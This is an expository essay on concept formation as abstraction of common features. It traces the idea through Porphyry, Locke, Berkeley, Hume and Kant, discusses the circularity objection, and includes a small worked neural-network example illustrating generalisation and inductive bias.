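# Concept formation as the extraction of common features, from Locke and Kant to machine learning

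## The classical view and the terms it needs

A concept, in the broad sense common to philosophy and psychology, is what a person uses to think of dogs or triangles in general rather than of a particular dog or triangle. People only ever meet particular things, which raises the question of where general concepts come from. One very old answer is that people compare particular things, drop whatever differs between them and keep whatever they share. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) uses the example of a human, a tiger and a dog. They differ in size, diet, gait and much else, but they all have hair, warm blood and milk for their young. Keeping only the shared features gives the concept *mammal*. This is the common-feature account of concept formation, and the step from the particular cases to the general concept is called abstraction.

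Otsuka traces the account to Aristotle's *Categories* and finds its mature form in the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662, and in Kant's lectures on logic. John Locke gave the best-known English version, in which children start with ideas of various people and leave out whatever is peculiar to each. Kant divided the process into three acts. The idea also appears in machine learning. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), a collection of reasoning tasks for video models, defines abstraction as extracting generalisable patterns from particular instances, which resembles Locke's account.

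### Concepts, features and extensions

Psychologists usually distinguish a concept from a category. The concept *dog* is the mental state a person uses to think of dogs, and the category is the dogs themselves (Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, *Categorization and Concepts*). Some philosophers instead use "concept" for an abstract object that many minds can grasp. The choice makes little difference to the question of where concepts come from. Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas*, take concepts to be general mental representations, and they add that anyone who prefers abstract objects can read their account as explaining how a mind gains access to those objects.

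The extension of a concept is the set of things to which it applies. Its intension is the set of features that determines what it applies to. Socrates and Caesar are in the extension of *human*, and philosophers have put features such as being rational and walking on two legs in its intension. A feature is a property that a thing has or lacks, or, in a learning system, a quantity that the system computes from its input. Psychologists often write features as ones and zeros, which they assign arbitrarily, so red can be 0 and blue 1.

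In theory, a word's intension determines its extension, but the features that come to mind with a word need not be the ones that determine what it applies to. Goldstone and colleagues report that people often judge dolphins and whales to have many of the features typical of fish, such as having fins and living in the ocean, but still class them as mammals.

Concepts are useful because they let us generalise, or apply what we learned from some examples to new ones. Someone who has met one slobbering dog will suspect that the next dog slobbers too. Such inferences can be wrong, as when a hiker recoils from an unusually placid rattlesnake, but Goldstone and colleagues point out that this mistake comes from a habit that keeps hikers alive.

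### The tree of general concepts

Dropping features from an intension usually widens the extension. Each feature is a condition that a thing must meet, so anything that meets all the conditions still meets the remaining ones when some are dropped. The extension may also gain things that failed only the dropped conditions. Thus, if the intension *J* is part of the intension *I*, the extension of *I* is contained in the extension of *J*.

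The containment need not be strict, because an added feature may already belong to everything that has the others. This is why the rule includes the word "usually". Porphyry, in *Introduction (or Isagoge) to the logical Categories of Aristotle*, the most influential ancient textbook on the subject, gives the capacity to laugh as a property that belongs to humans alone. If the intension of *human* is "rational, mortal animal, able to laugh", removing "able to laugh" leaves the extension unchanged, because on Porphyry's view all rational mortal animals can laugh.

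Repeating the operation produces a ladder of ever more general concepts. Porphyry's ladder runs down from substance through body, living body, animal, rational animal and human to individuals such as Socrates and Plato. Each step down adds a distinguishing feature. Most kinds divide into several narrower kinds, so the ladder is one branch of a tree, which later logicians named after Porphyry. He follows Aristotle in stopping at ten highest kinds. He rejects "being", the obvious candidate for a single kind above them, because the ten share that name without sharing a definition. Otsuka's modern reconstruction does have a single most general concept, *thing*, because he arranges concepts in a lattice, a mathematical structure in which any two concepts have a nearest common generalisation.

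The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Port Royal Logic* sets out a geometrical version that is easier to follow, from Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole's *Port-Royal Logic*. Someone who draws an equilateral triangle on paper and attends to it with all its circumstances has an idea of that one triangle. Ignoring the circumstances gives an idea that represents every equilateral triangle. Ignoring the equality of the sides gives an idea of triangles in general, and ignoring the number of sides gives an idea of plane figures. Arnauld and Nicole called the set of attributes in an idea its comprehension, an older word for intension, and they gave it priority over the extension. Removing an attribute from the comprehension produces a different idea, while applying the idea to only some of its objects, as in "some triangles", does not.

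Arnauld and Nicole describe a mental process, whereas Porphyry mostly describes an order among kinds and expressly declines to discuss whether the kinds exist in nature or only in thought. One can accept his tree without believing that anyone arrived at its kinds by comparing individuals.

### Acquisition, structure and correctness

Confusing an order of kinds with a process in a mind is one example of a wider problem. Discussions of the common-feature account often confuse three separate questions: how a person acquires a concept, what the concept consists in once acquired, and what makes it correct to apply the concept to a given thing.

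This account is mainly about how concepts are acquired, while the classical theory of concepts is about their structure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, that theory implies that every complex concept can be analyzed into conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. A thing must meet each condition to fall under the concept, and meeting all of them is enough. The two views fit together because the common features found by comparison can serve as the conditions in the definition, but neither view requires the other. A pupil can learn the definition of a triangle from a book without comparing anything. A child who has compared many birds might retain a prototype, a typical or average bird against which to measure new ones, rather than a list of conditions.

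The account also comes in stronger and weaker forms. Locke held that abstraction is the source of all general ideas. Laurence and Margolis argue that abstraction does produce general representations, but that some are almost certainly innate because the process needs general representations to work on. Evidence that people form some concepts by abstraction therefore doesn't establish that they form all concepts that way.

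Correctness is also a separate question, because a complete account of how someone learned to pick out skunks could still leave open what makes an animal a skunk. In experiments that Goldstone and colleagues describe, people were told about an animal that looks exactly like a raccoon but has the internal organs of a skunk, skunk parents and skunk offspring. They often classified it as a skunk. Presumably most of them had learned to recognise skunks by their looks, yet they did not treat looks as decisive.

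In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the common-feature tradition to explain how certain neural networks recognise objects in photographs. He limits his claim to how a system groups things, and deliberately sets aside whether a network has concepts in the more demanding sense that involves agreement between thinkers and objective standards. This restriction is sensible, because a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has a way of sorting, but people judge whether it sorts correctly by comparing its answers with labels that other people supplied.

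### Four senses of abstraction

"Abstraction" has at least four meanings in this literature. Buckner takes three from Gauker's *Words and Images* (2011) and adds a fourth from mathematics and logic. *Words and Images* itself argues that minds cannot abstract concepts from perception. The triangle can illustrate all four meanings.

The sense of abstraction closest to the common-feature account is leaving out differences. For example, a person who has seen many triangles of different sizes, positions and angles discards those differences and keeps three-sidedness. Laurence and Margolis note that readers of Locke disagree about whether the mind builds a new representation without the details or keeps the full representation and attends to only part of it, which is called selective attention. The *Port-Royal Logic* describes ignoring some circumstances and focusing on others, which sounds more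 like selective attention. The difference matters because a person can return to an ignored detail only if they kept the full representation.

Composition instead builds a general representation out of simpler features. Buckner quotes the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's suggestion that three line detectors, suitably joined to three corner detectors, could represent a triangle in general. Buckner doubts that this is enough by itself. Lines come in any length and corners can appear anywhere in the visual field, so each detector would already have to handle the variety that the theory was meant to explain.

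George Berkeley and David Hume rejected Locke's general ideas and held that one particular could stand for a whole class. A geometer reasons about the triangle on the page but relies only on its having three sides, so the result holds for other triangles too. Matthen gives an everyday example in *Comments on Gauker's Word and Image*. He is in his office expecting someone to come at ten and repair his computer, and he pictures John. His expectation is met if Mary arrives at ten, but not if John arrives at half past. The image is of John, but it can stand for anyone who might come because Matthen is indifferent to who turns up, though not to when. Gauker objects that nobody has explained which details a thinker should be indifferent to. Matthen admits that he does not know either, and he regards the question as a matter of psychology.

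Finally, abstraction can mean finding invariance, or what stays constant under change. Shifting, turning and stretching a triangle changes its position, orientation and angles, but not its number of sides. Likewise, the number of things in a set is the same whatever order they are counted in. For triangles, leaving out and invariance give the same result. Buckner observes that the right series of stretches, turns and shears will transform any triangle into any other. A property that survives all such changes therefore belongs to every triangle if it belongs to one. But leaving out requires a collection of examples with their features already marked, while invariance requires a set of permitted changes. Everyday concepts such as *chair* have no simple set of changes that transforms each member into every other, and for these Buckner replaces strict invariance with a tolerance that comes in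 degrees.

### Learning from examples

A small example from psychology can introduce the vocabulary of machine learning. Goldstone and colleagues reproduce a set of nine objects that Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer devised in 1978. Researchers have since used the set in at least 30 studies, presenting the objects as geometric forms, cartoon faces, rocket ships and other things. Each object has four features, each with a value of 1 or 0. Category A contains five objects (1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111), and category B contains four (1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000).

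Each object, together with its category label, is a training example, one of the cases from which a system learns. The object's string of feature values is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A learner that strictly followed the common-feature account would look for what the five A objects share and find nothing, because no feature has the same value in all five.

A neural network instead classifies objects using many simple units. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A single unit with the weights 2, 1, 2 and 1 and the constant −3 is enough for these nine objects. For the object 1010 it computes 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and for 1100 it computes 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. Its output is above zero for all five A objects and zero for all four B objects. In practice, training sets the weights.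 It starts from more or less arbitrary values and adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the errors on the training examples.

Larger networks consist of layers of units, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its input. A network for photographs typically begins with three numbers for every pixel, the intensities of red, green and blue. If the next layer has 500 units, it turns the photograph into a list of 500 numbers, or vector, which is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer. One can think of this vector as a point in a 500-dimensional space, and of the distance between two points as a measure of how similarly the network treats two inputs. In raw pixels, a cat seen from the front may lie closer to a dog seen from the front than to a cat seen from behind. Buckner describes the network's task as reshaping the space until the two cats are the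 closer pair.

Success on the training examples proves little, because a system that merely stored the nine objects with their labels would also classify all nine correctly but could not classify a tenth. Researchers therefore hold some examples back and test the trained system on those. Here, four features with two values each allow sixteen objects, which leaves seven for testing. For one of these, 1001, the unit described above computes 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, which means category B. A unit with the weights 3, 1, 2 and 2 and the constant −4 also sorts all nine training examples correctly, but for 1001 it computes 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, which means category A. The nine examples give no basis for choosing between the two units. Whatever leads a learner to settle on one of them, such as the starting weights, the method of adjustment or the design of the network, is part of its inductive bias, meaning its preference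 for one generalisation over others that fit the examples equally well.

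## Locke: leaving out what is peculiar to each thing

Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, starts by asking why most words apply to many things when everything that exists is a particular thing. He thinks general words were unavoidable. Nobody could remember a separate name for every sheep, crow, leaf and grain of sand. Such names would also be useless in conversation, because a listener who had never seen a particular crow would not know what its name stood for. And proper names do little to help people extend their knowledge, which they do by sorting things and making general statements about the sorts.

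How, then, do words come to be general? Locke's answer depends on his term "idea", which covers whatever a person has in mind when perceiving or thinking. One can set the argument out in five steps:

1. Everything that exists is particular.
2. Words stand for ideas in the mind of the person who uses them.
3. A general word therefore stands for a general idea.
4. The mind's first ideas come from particular things and represent only those things.
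5. The mind must therefore make its general ideas out of particular ones. It does so by separating them from time, place and anything else that ties them to one individual.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2 alone, since a word might stand for many particular ideas instead of one general idea. Locke tries to rule this out by arguing that "man" cannot stand for one particular man, because it would then be a proper name, or for many men, because "man" and "men" would then mean the same. He concludes that it must stand for a sort, by being the sign of an abstract idea with which things of that sort agree. *Abstract Ideas*, a set of university lecture notes on this chapter, rejects the argument about "man" and "men" because "The cat is a fearsome hunter" has a singular subject but is about every cat. The notes also contain a better argument for Locke's conclusion. Nobody who uses the word "triangle"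 can think of all triangles, and someone who thought of only a few might assume that every triangle has features that only those few have.

### From nurse and mother to animal

The simplest case of abstraction involves a single quality. In Locke's *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 1*, someone sees in chalk or snow today the same colour that milk had yesterday. He considers the colour apart from the time, the place and the other qualities that came with it. He lets it represent everything of that kind and calls it whiteness.

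Ideas of people and animals contain many qualities at once. A child begins with ideas of its nurse and its mother, which are like pictures of them and represent nobody else. Later the child notices that many other things resemble them in shape and in other ways, and forms an idea that fits them all, which it calls "man". Locke insists that the child only leaves out what is peculiar to Peter, James, Mary or Jane, and makes nothing new.

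The mind forms still more general ideas by repeating this operation. It forms the idea of an animal by leaving out the human shape and some other properties, and keeping a body with life, sense and spontaneous motion. Leaving out sense and spontaneous motion gives the idea of a living thing, and from there the mind proceeds to body, substance, being and thing. Each more general idea is part of the less general ideas below it. Porphyry's tree nests intensions in the same way, and Locke turns this structure into an account of how the mind forms ideas over time.

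Locke's account contains a small slip, because he lists body, life and nourishment as the contents of the idea of a living thing but did not list nourishment for animals. Perhaps he thought life included it. Still, removing items from a list cannot add one, so someone had to notice that plants and animals both take in nourishment.

Locke thinks that looking into one's own mind is proof enough of the account. He asks how anyone's idea of a horse differs from their idea of Bucephalus, Alexander the Great's horse, except by leaving something out. That is a fair challenge to people who think general ideas are something else. But Locke also claims that children's first ideas are of particular things, and introspection by adults is poor evidence for the order in which children learn.

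### Nominal and real essence

For Locke, a thing belongs to a sort because it agrees with an abstract idea, which he calls the nominal essence of the sort. The real essence of a thing is its inner constitution, on which its observable qualities depend. For a triangle the two are the same, because being a space enclosed by three lines both entitles a figure to the name and gives it its other properties. For the gold in Locke's ring they differ. Its colour, weight, ability to melt and similar qualities entitle it to the name "gold", but the arrangement of its tiny parts, which Locke did not know, produces those qualities.

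Locke calls the sorting of things "the workmanship of the understanding", although he accepts that nature makes many things alike, especially animals and whatever grows from seed. In his view, likeness prompts people to form a general idea but does not settle what they include in it. A child who has noticed only the shining yellow of gold calls the same colour in a peacock's tail gold. Another person adds great weight to the idea, a third also adds the ability to melt, and a fourth adds malleability, so each uses the word for a different idea. Locke also mentions disputes over whether certain newborns were human, and so whether to feed and baptise them. He argues that such disputes could not arise if nature had made the idea of a human being.

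This last argument proves less than he wants. Disagreement shows that people have different nominal essences, but they might be disagreeing about a boundary that exists in nature. Locke also does without real essences because nobody can sort things by a constitution that nobody knows. That was a reasonable position before modern chemistry. *Abstract Ideas* suggests that he would hold to it even now, arguing from impurities and isotopes (atoms of one element that differ in mass) that no two samples of a substance are exactly alike. But all gold atoms have 79 protons, and this common structure explains much of how gold behaves.

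Locke writes that if people knew the structure that makes gold malleable, they could be as certain that all gold is malleable as they are about the angles of a triangle. Without that knowledge, they can either include malleability in their idea of gold, which makes the statement true by definition, or test samples and conclude that it is probably true. Similarly, the common idea of a human being does not make it certain that hemlock will poison everyone. Shared observable features therefore let people sort things into kinds, but do not guarantee that the members of a kind share any further feature.

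### Berkeley and the general triangle

The passage that attracted the most criticism comes from Locke's argument that people do not begin with general principles. To support it, he stresses how hard general ideas are to form. The general idea of a triangle, he writes, must be neither right-angled nor oblique, and neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene (with three unequal sides), but "all and none of these at once". He adds that this idea is something imperfect that cannot exist, and that the mind forms it by combining parts of different and inconsistent ideas.

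The Irish philosopher George Berkeley thought that nobody has such an idea. In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge*, he concedes that he can separate some things in thought. He can imagine a hand apart from its body, or a man's upper half joined to a horse, because those parts could exist separately. But he cannot separate qualities that could not exist apart. Any hand he imagines has some particular shape and colour, and any man is tall, short or of middling height. A triangle must have sides in some proportion, so he cannot form an idea of a triangle with no particular proportion, and he invites readers to check whether they can.

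The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley* distinguishes three claims in Berkeley's case against abstract ideas: people cannot in fact form them, people do not need them for communication or knowledge, and the ideas are inconsistent. Berkeley supports the claim about communication by mocking Locke's view that general ideas take pains to form. If communication required such ideas, he jokes, children would have to tack together countless inconsistencies before they could chat about their sugar-plums and rattles.

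Scholars still disagree about which argument is Berkeley's main one against abstract ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to George Berkeley*, Kenneth Winkler and Douglas Jesseph take it to be that abstract ideas would be ideas of impossible objects, while others interpret it differently. *Abstraction, Inseparability, and Identity* (Baxter 1997) clarifies the objection by identifying Berkeley and Hume's assumption that an idea represents a thing by resembling it, so that an idea of something triangular is itself triangular. On that assumption, Locke's general idea of a triangle would have to be a triangle of no particular shape, which is impossible.

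The assumption is doubtful. The word "triangle" represents triangles without having three sides, and perhaps some ideas work more like words than like pictures. Even mental pictures may be less definite than Berkeley supposed, since someone can imagine a crowd without imagining an exact number of people. Locke did compare the child's first ideas to pictures, but that does not show he thought of the general idea as another picture with the details removed.

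### Partial consideration

Locke's defenders can reply better by treating abstraction as selective attention than by appealing to vague images. In a discussion of space, Locke writes that "a partial consideration is not separating". Someone can consider the sun's light without its heat, or a body's mobility without its extension, and need not imagine the light or the mobility existing alone. Similarly, a person has an idea of a particular triangle, with definite sides and angles, and considers only that it has three straight sides. Pearce (2019), in *Locke, Arnauld, and Abstract Ideas*, attributes this reading to Winkler and Michael Ayers.

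Locke's wording supports both sides. He says that the child who forms the idea *man* makes nothing new, which fits selective attention. But two paragraphs later he says the mind makes "a new distinct complex idea" when it forms *animal*, and elsewhere he says the understanding stores abstract ideas as standards for sorting things, which suggests separate representations. Still, the selective-attention reading makes sense of Locke's notorious triangle. He says that the general idea contains *parts* of inconsistent ideas, and those parts need not be inconsistent with one another. An equilateral triangle cannot be scalene, but the three-sidedness of one is compatible with the three-sidedness of the other.

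Berkeley came close to accepting this in the second edition of his book (1734; first edition 1710), where he added a concession to his discussion of triangles. He granted that a person may consider a figure merely as triangular, without attending to its particular angles or the relations between its sides, and may likewise consider Peter only as a man, or only as an animal. Berkeley denied that this yields an abstract idea of a triangle, because what a person does not attend to is still in the idea. But if Locke meant only partial consideration, he and Berkeley have little to disagree about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ayers concludes that Locke's abstract ideas are no different from Berkeley's particular ideas considered in a general way.

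Baxter thinks that this reading does not save Locke, because there is a deeper objection in Hume's principle that things are inseparable only if they are identical. On this principle, if a triangle's three-sidedness cannot exist apart from its particular shape, they are the same thing, and considering one without the other means thinking of something while not thinking of it. Locke would reject the principle, since he says outright that scarlet cannot exist without extension but that the two are distinct ideas. A geometrical example seems to support him. Every triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, and vice versa, yet a pupil can know that the sides are equal without having thought about the angles.

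### Hume's alternative

If there are no abstract ideas, something else must explain how people think about triangles in general. Berkeley's answer is that one particular stands for its whole class. Hume, in *Of abstract ideas*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, praises this answer as one of the greatest recent discoveries and adds an account of how this works.

People notice a resemblance among several objects and apply one name to all of them. After enough practice, hearing the name brings one of the objects to mind in full detail. It also revives a habit, a readiness to think of the others when needed. Suppose someone hears "triangle", pictures an equilateral one and then asserts that the three angles of a triangle are equal. The statement is true of the picture, but scalene and isosceles triangles "crowd in upon us", as Hume puts it, and we see the mistake. The same picture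 of an equilateral triangle an inch high can serve for "figure", "triangle" and "equilateral triangle", because each word revives a different habit and makes the thinker ready for different exceptions.

Hume also explains how people can attend to a shape without its colour. A person who sees a globe of white marble cannot separate its shape from its colour. After seeing a globe of black marble and a white cube, the person notices that the white globe resembles the black globe in shape and the cube in colour. The person then considers the white globe's shape by thinking of the whole globe while keeping in view its resemblance to the black one.

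Hume's view matters for the common-feature account because he denies that resemblance always comes from a shared part. He notes that blue and green are more alike than blue and scarlet, though each is a simple idea with no parts to share. *Abstract Ideas* objects to accounts like his that nobody could group things under a name without first perceiving something common to them. Hume can answer that perceiving a resemblance is enough. But he would still have to say how much a thing must resemble the others, and in what respect, to deserve the name, since blue also resembles scarlet somewhat.

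The greater gap in Hume's account is how the right instances come to mind. Hume compares the habit to reciting verses by heart, where the first word brings back the rest. But a memorised verse always continues in the same way, whereas the useful triangle depends on the claim under discussion. A scalene triangle refutes the claim that all triangles have equal angles, and a right-angled one refutes the claim that no triangle has a right angle. Selecting the relevant triangle seems to require a grasp of the very features that abstract ideas were meant to supply. Hume attributes the selection to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul" that he thinks no human effort can explain. Buckner, who uses neural networks to defend part of Locke's view, complains that Hume and Berkeley only moved the mystery elsewhere.

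### Two proofs about one triangle

Berkeley tests his view on the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. He imagines a drawn right-angled triangle with two equal sides and asks how a proof about that figure could hold for every other triangle. He does not write out the proof, but a standard one uses a line through corner A of a triangle ABC, parallel to the side BC. This line makes an angle with AB equal to the angle at B, and an angle with AC equal to the angle at C, because alternate angles between parallel lines are equal. Together with the angle at A, these two angles fill one side of the line, so the triangle's three angles add up to 180 degrees.

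A reasoner who wants to apply the result to all triangles must ignore the right angle, the equal sides and the size of the figure. According to Berkeley, she knows that she has ignored them because they are not mentioned in the proof. She can check that every step would still hold if the sides were unequal and none of the angles were right.

That answer works for this proof but fails for another proof of the same theorem. In the other proof, the same triangle rests on its longest side, BC, and a perpendicular from A meets BC at D. Each of the two smaller triangles is half a rectangle, so its angles add up to two right angles, and the angles of both triangles together add up to four. Subtracting the two right angles at D leaves the angles of the original triangle, which therefore add up to two right angles.

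This proof does not mention the right angle at A or the equal sides either, yet it does not cover every triangle, because it assumes that D lies between B and C. If the angle at B is obtuse, the perpendicular lands outside the triangle, and the angles left after the subtraction are not the triangle's three angles. The theorem still holds, and drawing the perpendicular from the largest angle repairs the proof, but the reasoner must first notice that she took the position of D from her diagram.

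An idea containing only three straight sides would have protected her, because it would have left the position of D open and the proof would have stopped there. With partial consideration, the other details of the triangle remain in her mind, and she can rely on them without realising it. The reading that avoids Berkeley's objection therefore loses the guarantee that a truly separate idea would have provided.

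Hume's reasoner will find the mistake if an obtuse triangle comes to mind. If none does, she cannot tell whether there are no exceptions or her habit has failed to produce one. Hume concedes that the habit sometimes fails and that this is a common source of bad reasoning.

Deriving each step from the definition of a triangle and from stated principles of geometry would settle the matter, since nothing in the definition puts D between B and C. Berkeley can accept this, because he distinguishes keeping a name to one definition, which he thinks necessary, from making it stand everywhere for one idea, which he thinks impossible. But Buckner warns that definitions don't solve every problem, because for centuries people took Euclid's principles about parallel lines to be necessary truths, until Bernhard Riemann conceived of a consistent geometry that violated them. Outside mathematics, there is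 often no agreed definition to check an inference against. Someone who learned the concept *dog* from a few dogs may not find out that an inference relied on a peculiarity of those dogs until she meets a dog without it.

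## Kant: comparison, reflection, abstraction and the charge of circularity

Immanuel Kant agreed with Locke that people leave out differences when they form general concepts, but he did not think that this alone could produce a concept. His best-known statement on the subject is in the *Logic* that Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled from Kant's lecture materials and published in 1800. Critics have found a problem for the whole common-feature account in the same passage: people seem able to notice what things share only if they already have the concept.

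### The spruce, the willow and the linden

Section 6 of the *Logic* describes three acts of the understanding, Kant's term for the ability to think with concepts. A person compares several representations, reflects on how one consciousness can take them in together, and abstracts from everything else in which they differ. Merritt (2015), in *Varieties of Reflection in Kant's Logic*, translates the example that Jäsche attached to this list. Someone sees a spruce, a willow and a linden. She compares them and notes that their trunks, branches and leaves differ. She then reflects on what they have in common, which is that each has a trunk, branches and leaves. Finally, she abstracts from the size and shape of these parts and so acquires the concept of a tree.

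Comparing and leaving out are familiar from Locke, but reflection is new. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* treats it as the essential act. Comparison reveals a shared mark (Kant's word for a feature), and in reflection a person becomes conscious that this mark holds of many things. Merritt's example is a green book and a green cup, which may be quite different shades. To think of both as green is to bring them under one rule, which could also cover any number of things nobody has seen yet. Having similar sensations on two occasions would not be enough. For Kant, then, a mark is general because of how a person uses it, whereas for Locke an idea becomes general by losing whatever tied it to one individual.

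The example of the trees, on which scholars have built much of their reading of Kant, may not be his. Late in life, Kant asked Jäsche to compile a handbook of his logic and gave him the copy of Georg Friedrich Meier's textbook from which he had lectured for decades. Kant had filled its margins and the loose sheets between its pages with notes. Merritt traces the three acts almost word for word to one of these notes, from the late 1770s or early 1780s, but finds no source there for the trees. She adds that there is no evidence that Kant approved the finished book.

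Jäsche probably took the example from students' lecture notes resembling the notebooks known as the Vienna and Warsaw logics. Seixas da Silva (2023), in *As Reflexões e as Lições de Lógica sobre a Formação de Conceitos*, quotes similar examples from two other students' notebooks. One has nearly the same three trees. In the other, the student compares pine and fir with willow and remarks that the conifers have cones where the willow has leaves. Kant may well have talked about trees in class, although students also copied from each other's notebooks, and a classroom illustration is weaker evidence of a considered theory than a note in his own hand. We can securely attribute the three acts to Kant, but not the tree example, on which the charge of circularity mostly rests.

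### What leaving out cannot do

Meier's textbook explains abstraction in four steps. One takes two concepts that are partly alike, such as *rational animal* and *irrational animal*, breaks each into its marks, obscures the marks that differ, and joins the remaining ones into the concept *animal*. The procedure starts from concepts, so it cannot explain where the first ones came from. This was not a problem for Meier, because he counted every sensation as a concept and allowed concepts of single things, such as the concept of Leibniz. Kant rejected both ideas. He held that all concepts are general and that only their use can be singular, as when someone uses the concept *tree* to say that this tree is hollow.

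In his lectures, Kant criticised Meier's account. According to student notes quoted by Seixas da Silva, Kant said that nobody can make a concept by abstraction, just as nobody can make money by stealing it. A thief only acquires money that already exists. Likewise, abstraction only makes existing representations general.

Locke could reply that he never claimed otherwise, since his child makes nothing new and only leaves things out. But Seixas da Silva thinks this reply exposes a weakness. Suppose a person gets the idea of white by separating a colour from everything that came with it in chalk, snow and milk. If what remains is general, then it was already general in the chalk. Locke would then have explained how people find general features in experience, but not how their ideas become general.

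Kant's lectures also separate two questions that the example of the trees does not distinguish. The first is where a concept's content comes from, which may be experience, the mind's own nature or invention. The second is how a representation with that content becomes general. In Kant's view, logic deals only with the second. Seixas da Silva illustrates the difference with the concept *house*. The three acts explain how someone can use the marks she has collected, whatever they are, to recognise an unlimited number of houses, but not why people include having a roof, windows, walls and doors in that concept and leave out being made of wood.

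This severely limits what the three acts can contribute to a theory of learning. Suppose a child has seen only wooden houses and includes wood in her concept of a house. She has compared, reflected and abstracted just as well as a child who leaves wood out, but she won't recognize a brick house as a house.

Kant traces the content of concepts to an earlier process, which he calls synthesis. The senses deliver a manifold, a variety of items that are not yet connected. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argues that the mind must combine these items before it can analyze anything. The result may at first be crude and confused, and analysis then makes it clearer. In a footnote to the second edition (1787), he applies this to common marks. To think of red in general is to think of a mark that can occur in many things together with other marks, such as roundness in a cherry or roughness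 in a brick. Nobody could think of red in that way without some grasp of how it combines with other marks. Researchers have since built a learning program around Kant's conditions for such combination.

The *Critique* also differs from Locke about what a concept is. Kant agrees with Berkeley that no image could fit every triangle, but he thinks the concept depends on a schema, a rule by which the imagination can produce a suitable shape. For a triangle, the rule might be to enclose a space with three straight lines. This rule doesn't fix the lengths of the lines, and it leaves open where a perpendicular from one corner will land, the detail that spoiled the second proof about Berkeley's triangle. A rule can also unite things that have no visible part in common, as this one does with triangles whose sides and angles all differ.

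Kant's other example is less convincing. The concept *dog*, he writes, signifies a rule by which the imagination can trace the shape of a four-footed animal in general, without restricting itself to any one shape from experience. That rule would fit cats as well as dogs, and nobody can write down a better one as they can for triangles. Kant concedes that schemata work by an art hidden in the depths of the human soul, which is hardly more informative than Hume's appeal to a magical faculty.

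### The charge of circularity

Why would anyone compare a spruce, a willow and a linden, rather than a spruce, a cow and a church? Merritt points out that the example assumes that the three trees belong together. Tillas (2014), in *How Do Ideas Become General in their Signification?*, raises the same question about Locke. A person who abstracts whiteness must have picked out experiences of white things to compare, and the obvious way to pick them out is to use the concept *white*. One can set out the objection as follows:

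1. To form the concept *white* by abstraction, a person must single out whiteness as something that several things share.
2. To single it out, she must notice that they share it.
3. To notice this, she must already have classed them together as white.
4. To class them together as white, she must have the concept *white*.
5. Abstraction therefore requires the concept that it was going to produce.

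Strictly, the tree example leads to a regress rather than a circle, because anyone forming the concept *tree* relies on other concepts, *trunk*, *branch* and *leaf*. Even *leaf* takes some learning. The student who contrasted conifers with the leafy willow evidently did not count needles as leaves, whereas Jäsche's observer finds leaves on a spruce. If people form *leaf* by abstraction too, they need still other concepts, and the series must either end in something they did not acquire by abstraction or return to where it started.

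Hannah Ginsborg, whom Seixas da Silva quotes, adds that having the simpler concepts would not be enough. Locke's child notices that many people are alike in shape and other qualities. But people are alike in countless ways, and Ginsborg asks how the child could know which of these belong to the concept *man* unless she already saw them as human beings. The same problem arises for the three trees, which are all rooted in the ground, taller than the observer and visible by daylight.

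Edmund Husserl's objection centers on the choice of the respect in which objects are compared. In *Logical Investigations*, he accuses empiricists of relying on "circles of similars" while forgetting that each object belongs to many such circles. A red triangle is in one circle with a red square and in another with a green triangle. Empiricists could distinguish the two circles by saying that the members of each are similar in a different way, but they would then have to explain what makes some similarities alike and others different. Appealing to similarities between similarities only raises the same question again. Husserl concludes that likeness presupposes something identical, the respect in which things are alike.

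Peter Geach and Wilfrid Sellars attacked the account on other grounds in the 1950s. Geach doubted that experience always contains a separate feature to single out. Someone looking at a red window pane does not have one sensation of red and another of mere colour, yet *red* and *coloured* are different concepts, so attending to a feature cannot be what distinguishes them. Geach took concepts to be abilities that people exercise in making judgements. His objection threatens the first premise of the argument above, and so the account itself, without appealing to circularity. Sellars argued that being able to notice a sort of thing already amounts to having the concept of that sort, so noticing cannot explain how anyone gets the concept. That supports the last two steps before the conclusion, if one accepts his demanding notion of noticing. For Sellars, awareness of sorts and resemblances depends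 on language, and a creature without language can at most respond differently to different things.

### Replies on Kant's behalf

Merritt answers that Kant was not trying to explain how people acquire concepts. She accepts that the passage about the trees is plainly circular if read as such an explanation. In her view, the three acts describe what it is to think with a general representation, and such a description may presuppose concepts without fault. Seixas da Silva similarly takes the acts to concern only a concept's generality. If they are right, the objection does not apply to Kant, because Ginsborg's question about which features belong to *man* concerns content, not generality. But the three acts then leave the origin of content unexplained, which is what most people wanted the common-feature account to explain.

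Even if we discard Jäsche's tree example, the problem remains in Kant's own writings. In an unpublished introduction to the *Critique of Judgment*, Kant says that to reflect is to compare representations "in relation to a concept thereby made possible". Merritt finds this puzzling, because the comparison seems to require the concept it makes possible.

Other interpreters think that Kant does have an account of how concepts are acquired and that it can avoid circularity. Ginsborg denies that classing things together requires a concept of what they share. She suggests that people are naturally disposed to sort things. A six-year-old, Alma, puts a piece of chalk with a stone rather than with a balloon, though she could not explain why. When Bruno puts the chalk with the balloon, she thinks he is doing it wrong or is not really sorting. On her account, concepts arise when people take a way of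 sorting to be appropriate, and people seldom disagree for long because most are inclined to sort alike.

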